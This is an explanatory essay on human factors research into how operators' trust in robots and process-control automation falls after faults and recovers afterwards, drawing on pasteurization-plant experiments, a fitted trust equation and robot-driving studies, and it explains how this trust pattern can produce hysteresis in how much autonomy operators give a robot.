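# Why operators lose trust in robots quickly and regain it slowly, and how this produces hysteresis in autonomy allocation

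## What do trust, autonomy allocation and hysteresis mean?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, see trust as one of the main reasons operators leave some machines running by themselves and take over from others. Many report that an operator's trust drops quickly when a machine fails and recovers slowly while it works well. When a robot's autonomy depends on this trust, the robot can be working as well as it did before a failure and still have less autonomy than it had then. Engineers call this kind of dependence on past events hysteresis.

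Suppose an operator supervises a warehouse robot from a screen. The robot can drive itself down the aisles, or she can steer it with a joystick. For months it drives itself and gets through about 95 aisles in 100 without touching anything. One morning it clips a shelf because dust has settled on a distance sensor, and she takes over with the joystick. A technician cleans the sensor that afternoon, so the robot could again manage about 95 aisles in 100, but a month later she is still steering it by hand.

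### Trust, and what operators do

In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Later robot studies often borrow this definition. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the robot in automatic mode. In Lee and See's account, operators' beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Researchers usually measure trust by asking operators for a rating, and reliance by logging which mode they pick.

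Trust and autonomy allocation tend to move together. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people play a hospital worker who, on each of 60 trials, either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it by remote control. They used the choices of 16 participants to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. When trust was high, the estimated probability of sending the robot out alone was 1.0 for simple deliveries and 0.91 for complicated ones. When trust was low, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.46, so people still sent the robot out alone about half the time. In both states, people relied on the robot slightly less for complicated deliveries, even though it succeeded equally often on both kinds.

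Reliance therefore depends on other things besides trust, including self-confidence, the operator's belief in her ability to do the task by hand. Lee and See report that operators tend to prefer manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low. They also cite a study of a car navigation aid, in which errors reduced trust in the aid and use of it more among drivers who knew the city. The warehouse operator may think the robot works well and still choose manual control because she knows she is good with a joystick.

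Payoffs also affect whether manual control is the better choice. In the delivery experiment, a successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery always earned 30. Since the robot succeeded three times in four, sending it out earned 12.5 points on average. A participant who knew the robot's success rate would have scored better by driving every time, though with more work. The robot would have needed to succeed on about 87% of deliveries to match manual delivery, so choosing manual control in this task is weak evidence of too little trust.

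People can also rely on a machine that they rate badly. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes an experiment in which a robot led people around a campus building by a roundabout route before a staged fire emergency. Even participants who had rated the robot a poor guide followed it in the emergency. In the experimenters' earlier simulation, ratings and behavior did agree. The difference has no settled explanation, but it is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

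Reliability is the share of tasks that a machine performs correctly, which is 95 in 100 for the warehouse robot. Lewis and colleagues distinguish it from a fault, a single and usually more drastic event. Experimenters tend to average reliability over a whole session, but they track the effects of a fault over time. Clipping the shelf was a fault that lowered the robot's reliability for a few hours at most.

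Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which can lead to disuse. They use temporal specificity to describe how closely trust follows changes in the machine's capability from one moment to the next. The operator was right to trust the robot less on the morning of the collision, but a month later her trust is miscalibrated because it still matches the robot's capability that morning.

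Calibration is hard to measure because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 does not translate into a success rate of 70%. Comparing ratings over time partly solves this problem. If she rated the robot 9 before the collision and 5 a month after it, and its reliability was the same on both dates, at most one of those ratings can be calibrated, and it could be either.

### Three claims inside "fast loss, slow recovery"

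The phrase runs together three claims that call for different measurements.

- Trust asymmetry: one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it.
- Slow recovery: trust needs more trials to come back than it needed to fall.
- Incomplete recovery: trust comes part of the way back and levels off below where it stood.

Evidence for asymmetry, slow recovery or incomplete recovery is not automatically evidence for the other two. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, 2021) examined how people adjust their trust from moment to moment and found that automation failures had a larger effect than successes, which supports asymmetry. To establish slow recovery, an experimenter has to count trials both as trust falls and as it rises, and to establish incomplete recovery, they have to continue until ratings stop rising.

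Few experiments run long enough to show whether recovering trust has levelled off. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) had twelve people drive a small robot through mazes taped out on tarps while a screen on the robot recommended directions. The advice was good on the first run, poor on the next two and good again on the fourth. Trust ratings fell and then recovered, except that several people gave a 10 after the first run and nobody did after the last. The changes were not statistically significant, and one good run at the end is too little to tell whether trust had stopped rising. The missing 10s may also reflect good calibration, since a robot that has sent someone into a dead end arguably deserves a lower rating.

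*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) raises the same difficulty. After the robot failed and apologised, average trust recovered 44% of its loss in one task and 38% in another. Participants gave these ratings soon after the apology, so the figures don't show how far trust would eventually recover. Lewis and colleagues write that trust returns after a violation, though "potentially not to the same level".

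Each claim can hold without the other two. For example, suppose trust is asymmetric, so that each failure lowers the operator's trust rating by two points and each success raises it by one. If the robot alternates between failure and success for ten trials, the rating falls from 9 to 4. Five successes in a row then bring it back to 9, so trust recovers fully in half the time it took to fall.

Now suppose a failure lowers trust by one point and a success raises it by one, so there is no asymmetry. If the operator lets the robot drive only one aisle in ten after a failure, she will need about ten aisles to regain the trust she lost in one, simply because she sees so few successes.

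The model that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted is close to this second case. After a failure, a person with high trust moved to low trust with a probability between 0.12 and 0.33, depending on whether the robot displayed an explanation, an apology or a denial. After a success, a person with low trust moved to high trust with a probability of 0.21. These probabilities show no clear asymmetry, although the message after each failure may have reduced the loss of trust. But people with low trust sent the robot out only about half the time, and in the model a manual delivery could not raise low trust. If only successes can restore high trust, a person with low trust who used the robot on every trial would take about six trials on average to regain it. At the rate at which people with low trust actually used the robot for simple deliveries, it would take about twelve.

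Trust can also recover incompletely without recovering more slowly than it fell. For example, an operator's trust rating might fall from 9 to 6 after three failures, then rise to 8 after two successes and stay there because the operator has concluded that the robot sometimes hits shelves. Each failure or success changes the rating by one point, so the rise is no slower than the fall.

### Who sets the robot's autonomy

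Trust affects the robot's work through autonomy allocation, the decision about how much of the task the robot does on its own. There may be only two modes to choose from, as in the warehouse, or many levels between full manual control and full autonomy.

In most experiments the operator decides how much autonomy the robot has. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a robot through a slalom course. They could let it drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot partly protected against collisions. Making the robot less reliable for part of a run changed people's trust in it, as well as how often and when they switched modes.

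In the other form, software estimates the operator's trust and adjusts the robot's behavior accordingly. Lewis and colleagues describe a system by Xu and Dudek that does this during a mission, estimating trust from the amount and type of the operator's interventions and from an occasional direct question. They also describe a controller that blends human and robot commands and gives the human more control when the human's modeled trust in the robot is low. Because reliance can differ from trust, designs like these can misjudge the operator's trust. An operator who takes the joystick to stay in practice produces the same log entry as one who no longer trusts the robot, and software that uses only the log would cut the robot's autonomy in both cases.

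The allocation affects what the operator can learn next, whoever decides it. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a machine they distrust, and that if they don't use it, they get little information that could raise their trust. The strength of this effect depends on the machine. If a system highlights possible targets on a display, an operator can ignore it and still see whether it was right. But an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust failed to recover fully in an early experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant. Evidence about the pump controller is mode-dependent, meaning that the operator gets it only while the controller is in use. The same is true of evidence about the warehouse robot's driving. The operator has steered the robot by joystick for a month,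 so she hasn't seen how well it drives itself with a clean sensor.

### Hysteresis, and two ways to get it

A household thermostat is the standard example of hysteresis. It might turn the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when the room warms to 21. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last.

For a supervised robot, reliability corresponds to temperature and the level of autonomy to the heating. Autonomy allocation shows hysteresis when a robot with the same current reliability is given different levels of autonomy depending on what came before. The warehouse robot had full autonomy one month and none the next, although its reliability was 95 aisles in 100 both times. Lee and See use the term in a similar sense, for a delayed response that depends on the direction of the change. They suggest it as a form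 of miscalibration that researchers might look for, but do not report finding it.

Two mechanisms can produce this pattern. The first is a slow response, which produces a lag loop. A thermometer inside a thick wooden box reads too low while the air outside warms and too high while it cools, so the same outside temperature gives two readings, and a plot of reading against temperature traces a loop. If the air warms and cools slowly enough, the thermometer keeps up and the loop disappears. The second mechanism is the persistence of two states over the same range of conditions, which produces lasting hysteresis. With a thermostat, "on" and "off" both persist over a range of temperatures, so however slowly the room passes through 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room is warming and off if it is cooling.

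The operator's trust could behave in either way. She might let the robot drive a few aisles each day, trust it a little more after each aisle it completes without error, and hand over the rest after some weeks. Her choice of mode would then lag behind the robot's reliability, as the boxed thermometer lags behind the air temperature. If the dust had built up and cleared over years, her trust would have kept pace and no gap would have opened.

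She may instead never let the robot drive. Each mode can then sustain itself, because she sees the robot succeed only when it drives, and without those successes her trust stays low. Lee and See describe a feedback of this kind, in which a small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to engage the automation and another to work by hand. The first then comes to trust it more, and the second may come to trust it less. Reluctance to switch could have a similar effect even in an operator who sees everything the robot does. If she switches to manual when her trust falls below 4 and returns to automatic only when it passes 7, then at 5 she stays in whichever mode she is already in.

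A month of manual driving could reflect either a temporary lag in trust or lasting hysteresis. Mathematical models define the difference exactly, but the practical test is to hold the robot's reliability steady and wait. If the loop is caused by lag, it closes with time. But an operator who never lets the robot drive may learn nothing new about it in a year, and her trust will change only if someone gets her to watch it drive.

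## What did the process-control experiments find about trust after faults?

Researchers who say that operators lose trust quickly and regain it slowly often cite Lee and Moray's 1992 paper *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*. In its experiment, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave in automatic mode. They had to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or leaving it so cool that it had to be recirculated.

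According to Yang, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. The faults varied in size. With an average fault of 30%, a participant who asked for a flow of 100 would get about 70 or 130, with some random variation.

Yang reports that trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped a lot after the faults. Asymmetric trust would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. By trial 26 the participants had seen many trials without a fault, so they learned more from a fault than from another fault-free trial. If their ratings were already high, the ratings also had more room to fall than to rise. A fairer test would compare the drop when a fault starts with the rise when the same fault ends.

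### The trust equation

Lee and Moray first fitted a regression in which trust depended on the plant's output and any fault on the current trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that this left no room for the effects of earlier trials. Lee and Moray therefore also fitted a time-series equation, in which trust depends partly on the trial before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, give the fitted coefficients. Multiplied out, the equation is:

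T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is the trust rating on trial t, and T(t−1) is the rating on the previous trial. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average faults of 15, 20, 30 and 35%, and 0 for no fault. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The full model also has a random term for other influences.

The first term carries 57% of the previous rating forward. If nothing else changes, the gap between trust and its eventual level shrinks by 43% per trial. Trials lasted about six minutes, so half the gap closes in seven or eight minutes.

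The next two terms give the direct effect of a fault. Each unit of fault size lowers trust by 0.74 points on the trial when the fault occurs, then adds back 0.296 points on the next. The initial drop in trust therefore fades faster than it would through the first term alone.

The last two terms give the effect of performance. If performance falls by 10 percentage points, trust falls by 0.62 points at once and, if performance stays low, eventually by a total of about 1.1 points. A pump fault can therefore reduce trust directly and through lost production.

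The table shows the trust levels the equation gives for a fault of the largest size, code 4. Performance stays at 79%, so trust is 9.00 when there is no fault. In the last column, the fault has lasted long enough for trust to settle at 4.87 before someone repairs the pump.

| Trials since the change, counting the first as 1 | Fault lasts one trial | Fault starts and continues | Long-lasting fault ends |
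|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 7.83 |
| 2 | 8.50 | 5.54 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 8.71 | 5.25 | 8.62 |
| 4 | 8.84 | 5.09 | 8.78 |
| 5 | 8.91 | 4.99 | 8.88 |

After a one-trial fault, trust falls by almost three points in a single trial, then takes four more trials to return to within a tenth of a point of its old level. Inertia alone makes the loss look fast and the recovery slow. When the fault lasts, trust falls and later recovers at the same rate, with 72% of the change on the first trial in each direction.

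The equation always behaves this way because its coefficients are the same whether trust is rising or falling, so it cannot represent trust asymmetry. It also cannot represent incomplete recovery, since trust in the equation always returns to its old level once the fault is gone and performance is back to normal. If participants did lose trust faster than they regained it, fitting this equation would have combined the two speeds into one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence against asymmetry and no evidence for it. To test for asymmetry, Lee and Moray would have needed separate coefficients for faults starting and faults ending, and enough faults to estimate both.

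Raeth and Reising ran into this limit when they adapted the equation to fighter pilots. Drawing on Victor Riley's work on automation use, they wanted trust to return more slowly and less fully after a loss, so they added a ceiling on recovery that falls as recent faults, poor performance and danger increase. They chose the formula for this ceiling without fitting it to pilots' ratings, so their simulations show what incomplete recovery might look like but do not add evidence that it happens.

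They also explain why the equation goes back only one trial. Lee and Moray tried adding information from two and three trials back, and the fit did not improve. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, concludes from this that only the one or two most recent experiences affect trust. That slightly overstates the result, because each rating carries over part of the one before it. About a third of the gap in trust remains two trials after a disturbance, and about 6% remains after five.

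### Did trust recover fully?

Later researchers disagree about how far trust recovered after the faults. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, write that trust "failed to recover fully" when the pump's reliability improved. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a University of Tsukuba thesis, also takes the experiment to show that trust did not return to its previous level. But Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), write that trust fell after faults and "recovered shortly after".

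The abstract of the 1992 paper includes neither a recovery time nor a final level of trust, so it doesn't show which reading is correct. Gao's co-author, John Lee, ran the experiment with Moray, which is a reason to give more weight to the "failed to recover fully" reading.

The two readings may also be compatible. Trust could recover most of the way within a few trials and then level off a little below where it started. The recovery would then be quick, as one reading holds, but also incomplete, as the other holds.

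They could also be describing different faults. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis, reports four experiments with a pasteurization plant. In the first, the effects of both transient and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials. After a transient fault, the pump works again, and participants may come to trust it as before. If the fault continues, their low trust may simply match how well the pump works.

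Jieun Lee adds that participants in the 1992 experiment could rebuild some trust even while a fault continued. This fits the equation if participants learn to work around the faulty pump. When the fault is constant, each 10 percentage points of performance they regain eventually adds about 1.1 points of trust in the equation. Trust may therefore rise after a fault because the operator has become better at managing the faulty machine, even if it hasn't been repaired.

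### Trust, self-confidence and the choice of mode

In his second experiment, John Lee tested whether trust could predict how much operators used the automatic controllers. Lee and Moray developed this work in a 1994 article with the same title as the thesis. Because reliance also depends on self-confidence, they used the difference between trust and self-confidence as a predictor.

In the form that Raeth and Reising give, use of automation on a trial depends on four things:

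- how much the operator used it on the previous trial;
- her trust minus her self-confidence;
- her general bias for or against automation;
- random variation.

John Lee reports that in the second experiment, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. These percentages are high for human behavior, but they measure the fit of the whole model, so they don't show how much a change in trust alone would change use. Some of the fit comes from biases unrelated to recent faults. If operators tend to stay in their current mode, previous use also predicts present use well, regardless of trust.

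The model again described the operators' choices in the third experiment, which used different fault conditions. The individual biases in the model also matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, which suggests that the biases did more than improve the fit.

Gao and Lee note that operators in these studies seldom used automation for only part of a trial. They tended to leave the controller in automatic mode for the whole trial when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to run it by hand throughout when their self-confidence was higher. A small loss of trust could therefore switch an operator from automatic to manual control if trust had been only slightly above self-confidence, while a large loss might change nothing if trust had been far above it.

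The same comparison gives operators a reason to stay in manual mode after their trust has recovered. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 9 and her self-confidence at 8. A fault lowers her trust to 6, and she switches to manual. If a week of manual practice raises her self-confidence to 9.5, she may still prefer to run the pump by hand even after her trust returns to 9. There is some evidence that practice has this effect. In a later experiment with a version of the plant, described by Gao and Lee, self-confidence rose markedly when operators used manual control during automation faults.

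Trust and self-confidence also seem to respond to different events. The *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that real or apparent system errors reduced trust, while accidents the operators experienced reduced self-confidence. Repairing the pump might therefore restore trust without reversing any change in self-confidence.

### How small a fault is enough?

In 1996, Muir and Moray published two further experiments with a simulated plant, based on Bonnie Muir's doctoral work. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. This fits the 1992 equation, in which a fault lowers trust directly as well as by reducing performance.

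Distrust could also spread. When a pump's display worked badly, operators trusted the pump's control system less, even though the control system worked well. Their distrust did not spread to independent pumps of a similar kind. An operator may therefore distrust parts of a machine that never failed, and repairing the faulty part may not be enough to restore her trust in the rest.

Operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. They also monitored it more closely when they trusted it less, as John Lee found in his fourth experiment. Closer monitoring should help trust recover, since an operator who is watching will see the automation succeed. But an operator can only see how well a pump controller works while it is on, so closer monitoring doesn't help if distrust has led her to switch it off.

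Muir and Moray compared pumps with different control and display properties, and operators filled in trust questionnaires after each session. Their results are therefore better evidence of how far faults lower trust than of how many trials trust takes to recover.

### Errors, disagreements and recovery

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that can change its own level of control and, when time is short, make a safety decision without the operator's approval. They fitted a first-order lag model, in which trust moves only part of the way toward a new level at each step. Trust declined when the automation made an error, and also when the operator disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right.

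The operator's count of a machine's successes and failures can therefore differ from the experimenter's. If she mistakes a correct action for an error, her trust falls even though the experimenter records a success. An operator who has begun to doubt a machine may disagree with it more often, including when it is right. This could slow the recovery of trust after a fault even if she weighs successes and errors equally.

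Itoh and colleagues also studied cases in which the automation carried out a safety action and the operator could not intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was 100% reliable, but participants tended to lower their ratings when it was highly but not entirely reliable. Operators may likewise lose trust in a robot that sets its own level of autonomy if it makes even occasional errors.

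The same three researchers published another study in 2000, *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks*. Yang cites it among the studies in which trust rose after successes and fell after failures. The EUROCONTROL review groups it with work in which reliability strongly affected trust, while the effect of reliability on self-confidence depended on whether operators could distinguish their own influence on the plant from the automation's. These findings support a link between faults and trust, but they don't show how quickly trust recovers.

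Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, whose work the review also describes, found more direct evidence that trust recovers. Participants ran a process-control simulation and could delegate some of its subsystems to automation or to another operator. Faults in the automation reduced trust abruptly, and fault-free running afterwards restored it. The researchers argued that an abrupt drop makes sense in an industrial plant and may even be essential when a fault calls for immediate action. By that argument, losing trust quickly could be good judgment, and the problem would be distrust that persists after the repair.

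### The replications

Jieun Lee replicated Muir and Moray's work twice for her thesis, using a new version of the milk pasteurization plant. Milk had to reach a temperature between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, with cooler milk sent back to the start and hotter milk discarded. The first replication used twelve male students, and the second used engineering students, balanced by gender. Lee also published a replication with colleagues, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021).

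The replications did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding about the order in which different beliefs about a machine shape trust. Muir had expected operators to base their trust first on predictability (the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (they can rely on the machine as a whole), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations they have not yet seen. Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first and predictability the best at the end. In Jieun Lee's experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor from the beginning. In her second replication, faith became the best predictor at one stage, when participants had come to understand how all the subsystems worked.

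FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues as a failed replication of Muir and Moray. The failure concerns the order from faith to predictability, which Lee and colleagues set out to replicate, not whether trust fell after faults.

Jieun Lee's conclusions about faults are closer to the earlier work. She reports that trust grew as people used the machine, and that error-free running could restore trust lost to a fault. She also concluded that both the occurrence and the type of fault could have relatively small effects on trust in process-control tasks, although she had expected faults that varied unpredictably to reduce trust more than constant ones, which operators can learn to anticipate. Yang describes much larger drops in trust in the 1992 experiment.

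The difference may be partly due to how trust was measured. Lee and Moray asked for a rating after every trial, so they could record trust at its lowest. The replications followed Muir and Moray's procedure, in which ratings came after a longer period of work and could miss a drop that had already faded. According to the 1992 equation, a one-trial fault of the largest size lowers trust by almost three points at first, but one trial later trust is only half a point below its earlier level.

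The first replication may also have had too few participants to measure the effect of a fault precisely, or to distinguish full recovery from nearly full recovery. Jieun Lee chose the sample size of twelve by calculating how many people she would need to detect the link between faith and overall trust early in the experiment.

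## What did measuring trust while people drive a robot add?

A questionnaire after a robot's run gives one number for a period in which trust may have fallen and risen again. If the operator's answer reflects her average trust, a few bad minutes and a few good ones can cancel out. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of an experience best, so her answer may depend on when the robot failed as well as how badly. Lewis and colleagues point out that questionnaires work well enough for machines that err at a constant rate but interrupt the task too much to track trust from moment to moment.

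Desai and colleagues measured trust only after each run in their 2012 experiment. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) also asked people about their trust while they were driving. The two experiments used much the same task, so comparing them shows how much reported trust depends on when researchers ask.

### A course with planned failures

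Holly Yanco, Munjal Desai and two colleagues describe the method in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016). Participants drove a robot around five boxes in a hallway, watching through its cameras. Labels on the boxes showed whether to go left, go right or make a U-turn. The experimenters said that the robot read the same directions from barcodes and might sometimes misread them. In fact, the robot followed a stored path, so the experimenters could decide when it would pass a box on the wrong side.

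Participants could switch at any time between the fully autonomous mode and the shared mode, in which they could easily override the robot, and the top speed was the same in both. They also had to look for four simulated victims and do a secondary task, so letting the robot drive saved them effort. But relying on it while it was failing could cost them money, because their pay of up to $30 depended partly on a score out of 100, and each box passed on the wrong side took 20 points off that score in either mode.

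Participants who took over could still see on the screen which way the robot would have gone. Their evidence about its ability therefore did not depend on who was driving, whereas the warehouse operator's does, so their trust should have recovered more easily.

Everyone began with a run at full reliability, followed by four more runs in an order that varied between participants. One of the four had no drop in reliability, and the other three had one drop each, either early, in the middle or late. The robot worked properly at the start of every run, and each drop lasted about a third of the course.

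In the 2013 experiment, participants reported every 25 seconds whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Each run covered about 61 meters and took at least eight and a half minutes, so it produced 20 or more answers. The researchers plotted these answers over time and summarized each run by the area under the trust curve. The area is smaller if trust falls early and stays low than if it falls only at the end.

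The answers give the direction of each change in trust but not its size, so a slight doubt and a complete loss of confidence both count as one "decreased". The curve therefore can't show trust asymmetry, but it can show when trust starts to fall or rise and how long that continues.

### Did early failures do more damage?

Lewis and colleagues report that in the 2012 experiment, trust ratings given after the run fell most when reliability dropped in the middle or at the end. But in answers collected during runs in 2013, early drops hurt trust in a way that middle and late drops did not, according to Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Desai and colleagues concluded that ratings given after a run had masked this loss.

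The two measures could disagree in this way even if people reacted as strongly to late failures as to early ones. Suppose an operator answers the trust question 18 times per run. Her trust starts at 0, falls one step at each of the six answers she gives while the robot is unreliable, and then rises one step at every second answer.

| When the robot is unreliable | Trust at the end of the run | Average trust over the run |
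|---|---|---|
| Early (answers 2 to 7) | −1 | −3.2 |
| Middle (answers 7 to 12) | −3 | −2.7 |
| Late (answers 13 to 18) | −6 | −1.2 |

If a questionnaire measures an operator's trust at the end of a run, a late drop in the robot's reliability looks worst. Researchers who instead use the area under the trust curve, which ranks the runs in the same order as average trust, will find that an early drop looks worst. The operator reacts to the failures in the same way each time, but an early drop leaves more time for her trust to stay below its starting level.

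The difference between early and middle drops still gives some evidence about recovery. If people reacted to both alike and their trust recovered fully within a third of a run, or about three minutes at top speed, the two areas should have been equal. They differed, so either trust took longer than that to recover or people reacted differently to early failures.

The chapter in Mittu and colleagues favors the second explanation. It describes the effect of early drops as more immediate, and says the effect lasts through the run because early drops also impede recovery. The area alone can't separate this from the effect of timing, so researchers need to compare how steeply the curve falls during each drop and how far it rises over the same number of answers afterwards.

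An operator who has seen little of a robot may react more strongly to a failure because they have few successes to weigh against it. However, "early" here means early in a run, and participants had already driven two practice runs and a full run without planned errors, so they were no longer forming a first impression of the robot.

Desai and colleagues also found that trust showed inertia. Lewis and colleagues describe similar inertia in Lee and Moray's pasteurization experiment, where trust reached its lowest point only after six trials with a continuing fault. Trust can have inertia without being asymmetric, as the equation fitted to that experiment shows.

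### When did people change modes?

How often people switched modes depended on when the robot became unreliable. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed the 2012 data and counted 125 switches in runs with an early drop in reliability, 181 with a middle drop and 94 with a late drop. These totals include switches in both directions. A late drop may have produced the fewest because it left little time to switch back, but that can't explain why an early drop produced fewer than a middle one.

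After each wrong turn, participants heard an audio message giving the number of errors so far and the penalty. Kaniarasu and colleagues linked only 39 of the 400 switches to these messages.

The evidence on timing is mixed. People took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode after a drop in the middle of a run as after an early one. But when Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches that followed a warning, people took longest after an early drop. I don't rely heavily on this second result because it draws on fewer switches than the first. The runs with early drops had only 11 switches that followed a warning, counting those both into and out of the autonomous mode.

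Both timings concern how soon people gave up on the autonomous mode. How soon they went back to it once the robot was working again matters more for hysteresis.

Trust and mode choice did not always go together. Among people who switched modes after a warning, those who had heard more warnings beforehand trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (correlation 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own and settled for the easier mode. Spending more time in autonomous mode could also have caused the extra warnings, since someone who leaves a failing robot in that mode will hear more of them.

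The chapter in Mittu and colleagues reports no direct correlation between trust and mode choice, although studies of other automation had regularly found one. In one experiment, the researchers changed the interface so that participants were less aware of what was happening around the robot. People then used the autonomous mode more and trusted the robot more, even though they rated its performance lower. The researchers suspect that driving by hand had become so difficult that people had to rely on the robot, which raised their trust in it.

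*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) also found high trust alongside more manual control. Among operators who received high-level information about the robot's situation, those who trusted the system more used remote control more. The information helped operators change the robot's level of autonomy faster when necessary.

The 2013 experiment tested whether showing people the robot's confidence would change their trust or choice of mode. Twelve people drove without this feedback, and 16 drove with one of two versions of a confidence indicator, eight people per version. According to Yanco, trust did not differ between the groups, but people with feedback chose modes better and switched more often. They also had a higher workload, so she recommends showing the feedback only when the robot is failing.

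According to the chapter, trust possibly did not rise because of what the indicator could show. It showed that the robot's confidence had dropped but not why, and at best it could show that the robot was working as intended.

Age may account for some of the extra switching. The average age was 37 in the group without feedback and 22 in the group with it, and the chapter reports that older participants switched modes less often. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

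### How much can twelve people show about recovery?

The 12 people without feedback each drove one run with an early drop, one with a middle drop and one with a late drop. Since a late drop leaves little or no time for recovery, most of the evidence about recovery comes from the 24 runs with early or middle drops. After an early drop, participants saw the robot working properly for at most two thirds of a run, or less than six minutes at top speed. That is long enough to show that trust can stay low for several minutes after the robot's reliability returns, but too short to show where trust levels off.

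The 16 people with feedback add more runs, but the indicator could show them when the robot's confidence had returned. Their trust may therefore recover differently from that of an operator who has to work this out by watching the robot.

The chapter also describes a longer experiment that gives some indirect evidence. Participants came back for repeated sessions, and the researchers found no significant differences between sessions two and six on any measure. If every drop in reliability had caused a large, lasting loss of trust, trust should have declined from session to session. The researchers could still have missed a small lasting loss, or a larger one that happened in the first session and never grew.

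### A slider that people could move at any time

Trust ratings collected at fixed intervals can miss the moment when trust changes. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 participants told a robot arm in a simulated space station where to put colored blocks on a rack, and could adjust a trust slider from 0 to 100 at any time.

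The arm ran one of two programs. Gamma always put the block in the right place, while Echo got it wrong half the time. Each participant completed ten trials of four blocks, with one program chosen at random for each trial and its name shown on the screen.

Participants moved the slider during only 556 of 2,061 grasps (about 27%), most often during the last grasp of a trial. Dekarske and colleagues modeled the timing of these ratings and found that it depended most on whether the arm had put the block down. Once it had, people gave ratings at about seven times the previous rate in the first three grasps and about ten times in the last. Whether the arm had placed the block correctly made little difference to the timing, and the person's level of trust made almost none.

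The outcome still affected what people reported. In 85% of responses to a survey afterwards, participants named accuracy or block placement as a reason for changing their trust. On average, the slider fell by 14.7 points when people moved it during an Echo trial and rose by 16.3 when they moved it during a Gamma trial. These similar averages are weak evidence against trust asymmetry, because the slider stayed where participants left it between trials. Someone who had learned how good each program was would move it down for Echo and back up by about the same amount for Gamma.

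Letting people choose when to report their trust could make recovery look slower than it is, if they report losses sooner than gains. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people consciously consider their trust when someone asks about it or when events defy their expectations. With a robot that usually works, a failure is more surprising than a success. Suppose a failure lowers an operator's trust by 10 points and she moves the slider at once. Each of the next five successes restores two points, but she doesn't move the slider again until the fifth, so her gradual recovery is recorded as a single late jump.

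The experiment does not show that people behave this way, since success and failure had little effect on when they moved the slider. However, the timing model includes only grasps in which they moved it, so it can't show whether they left more gains than losses unreported. They gave 303 ratings with Echo and 253 with Gamma, which might reflect a slight tendency to report losses more often. But Echo placed half its blocks correctly, so these totals don't separate ratings after failures from ratings after successes.

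Regular questions reduce this bias because the operator has to answer after successes as well as failures. But they don't remove it if she can report only the direction of a change. If she is asked every 25 seconds, she might answer "stayed the same" after each two-point gain and never report that her trust had recovered. A numerical rating at fixed intervals would record such gains, but it would interrupt her more.

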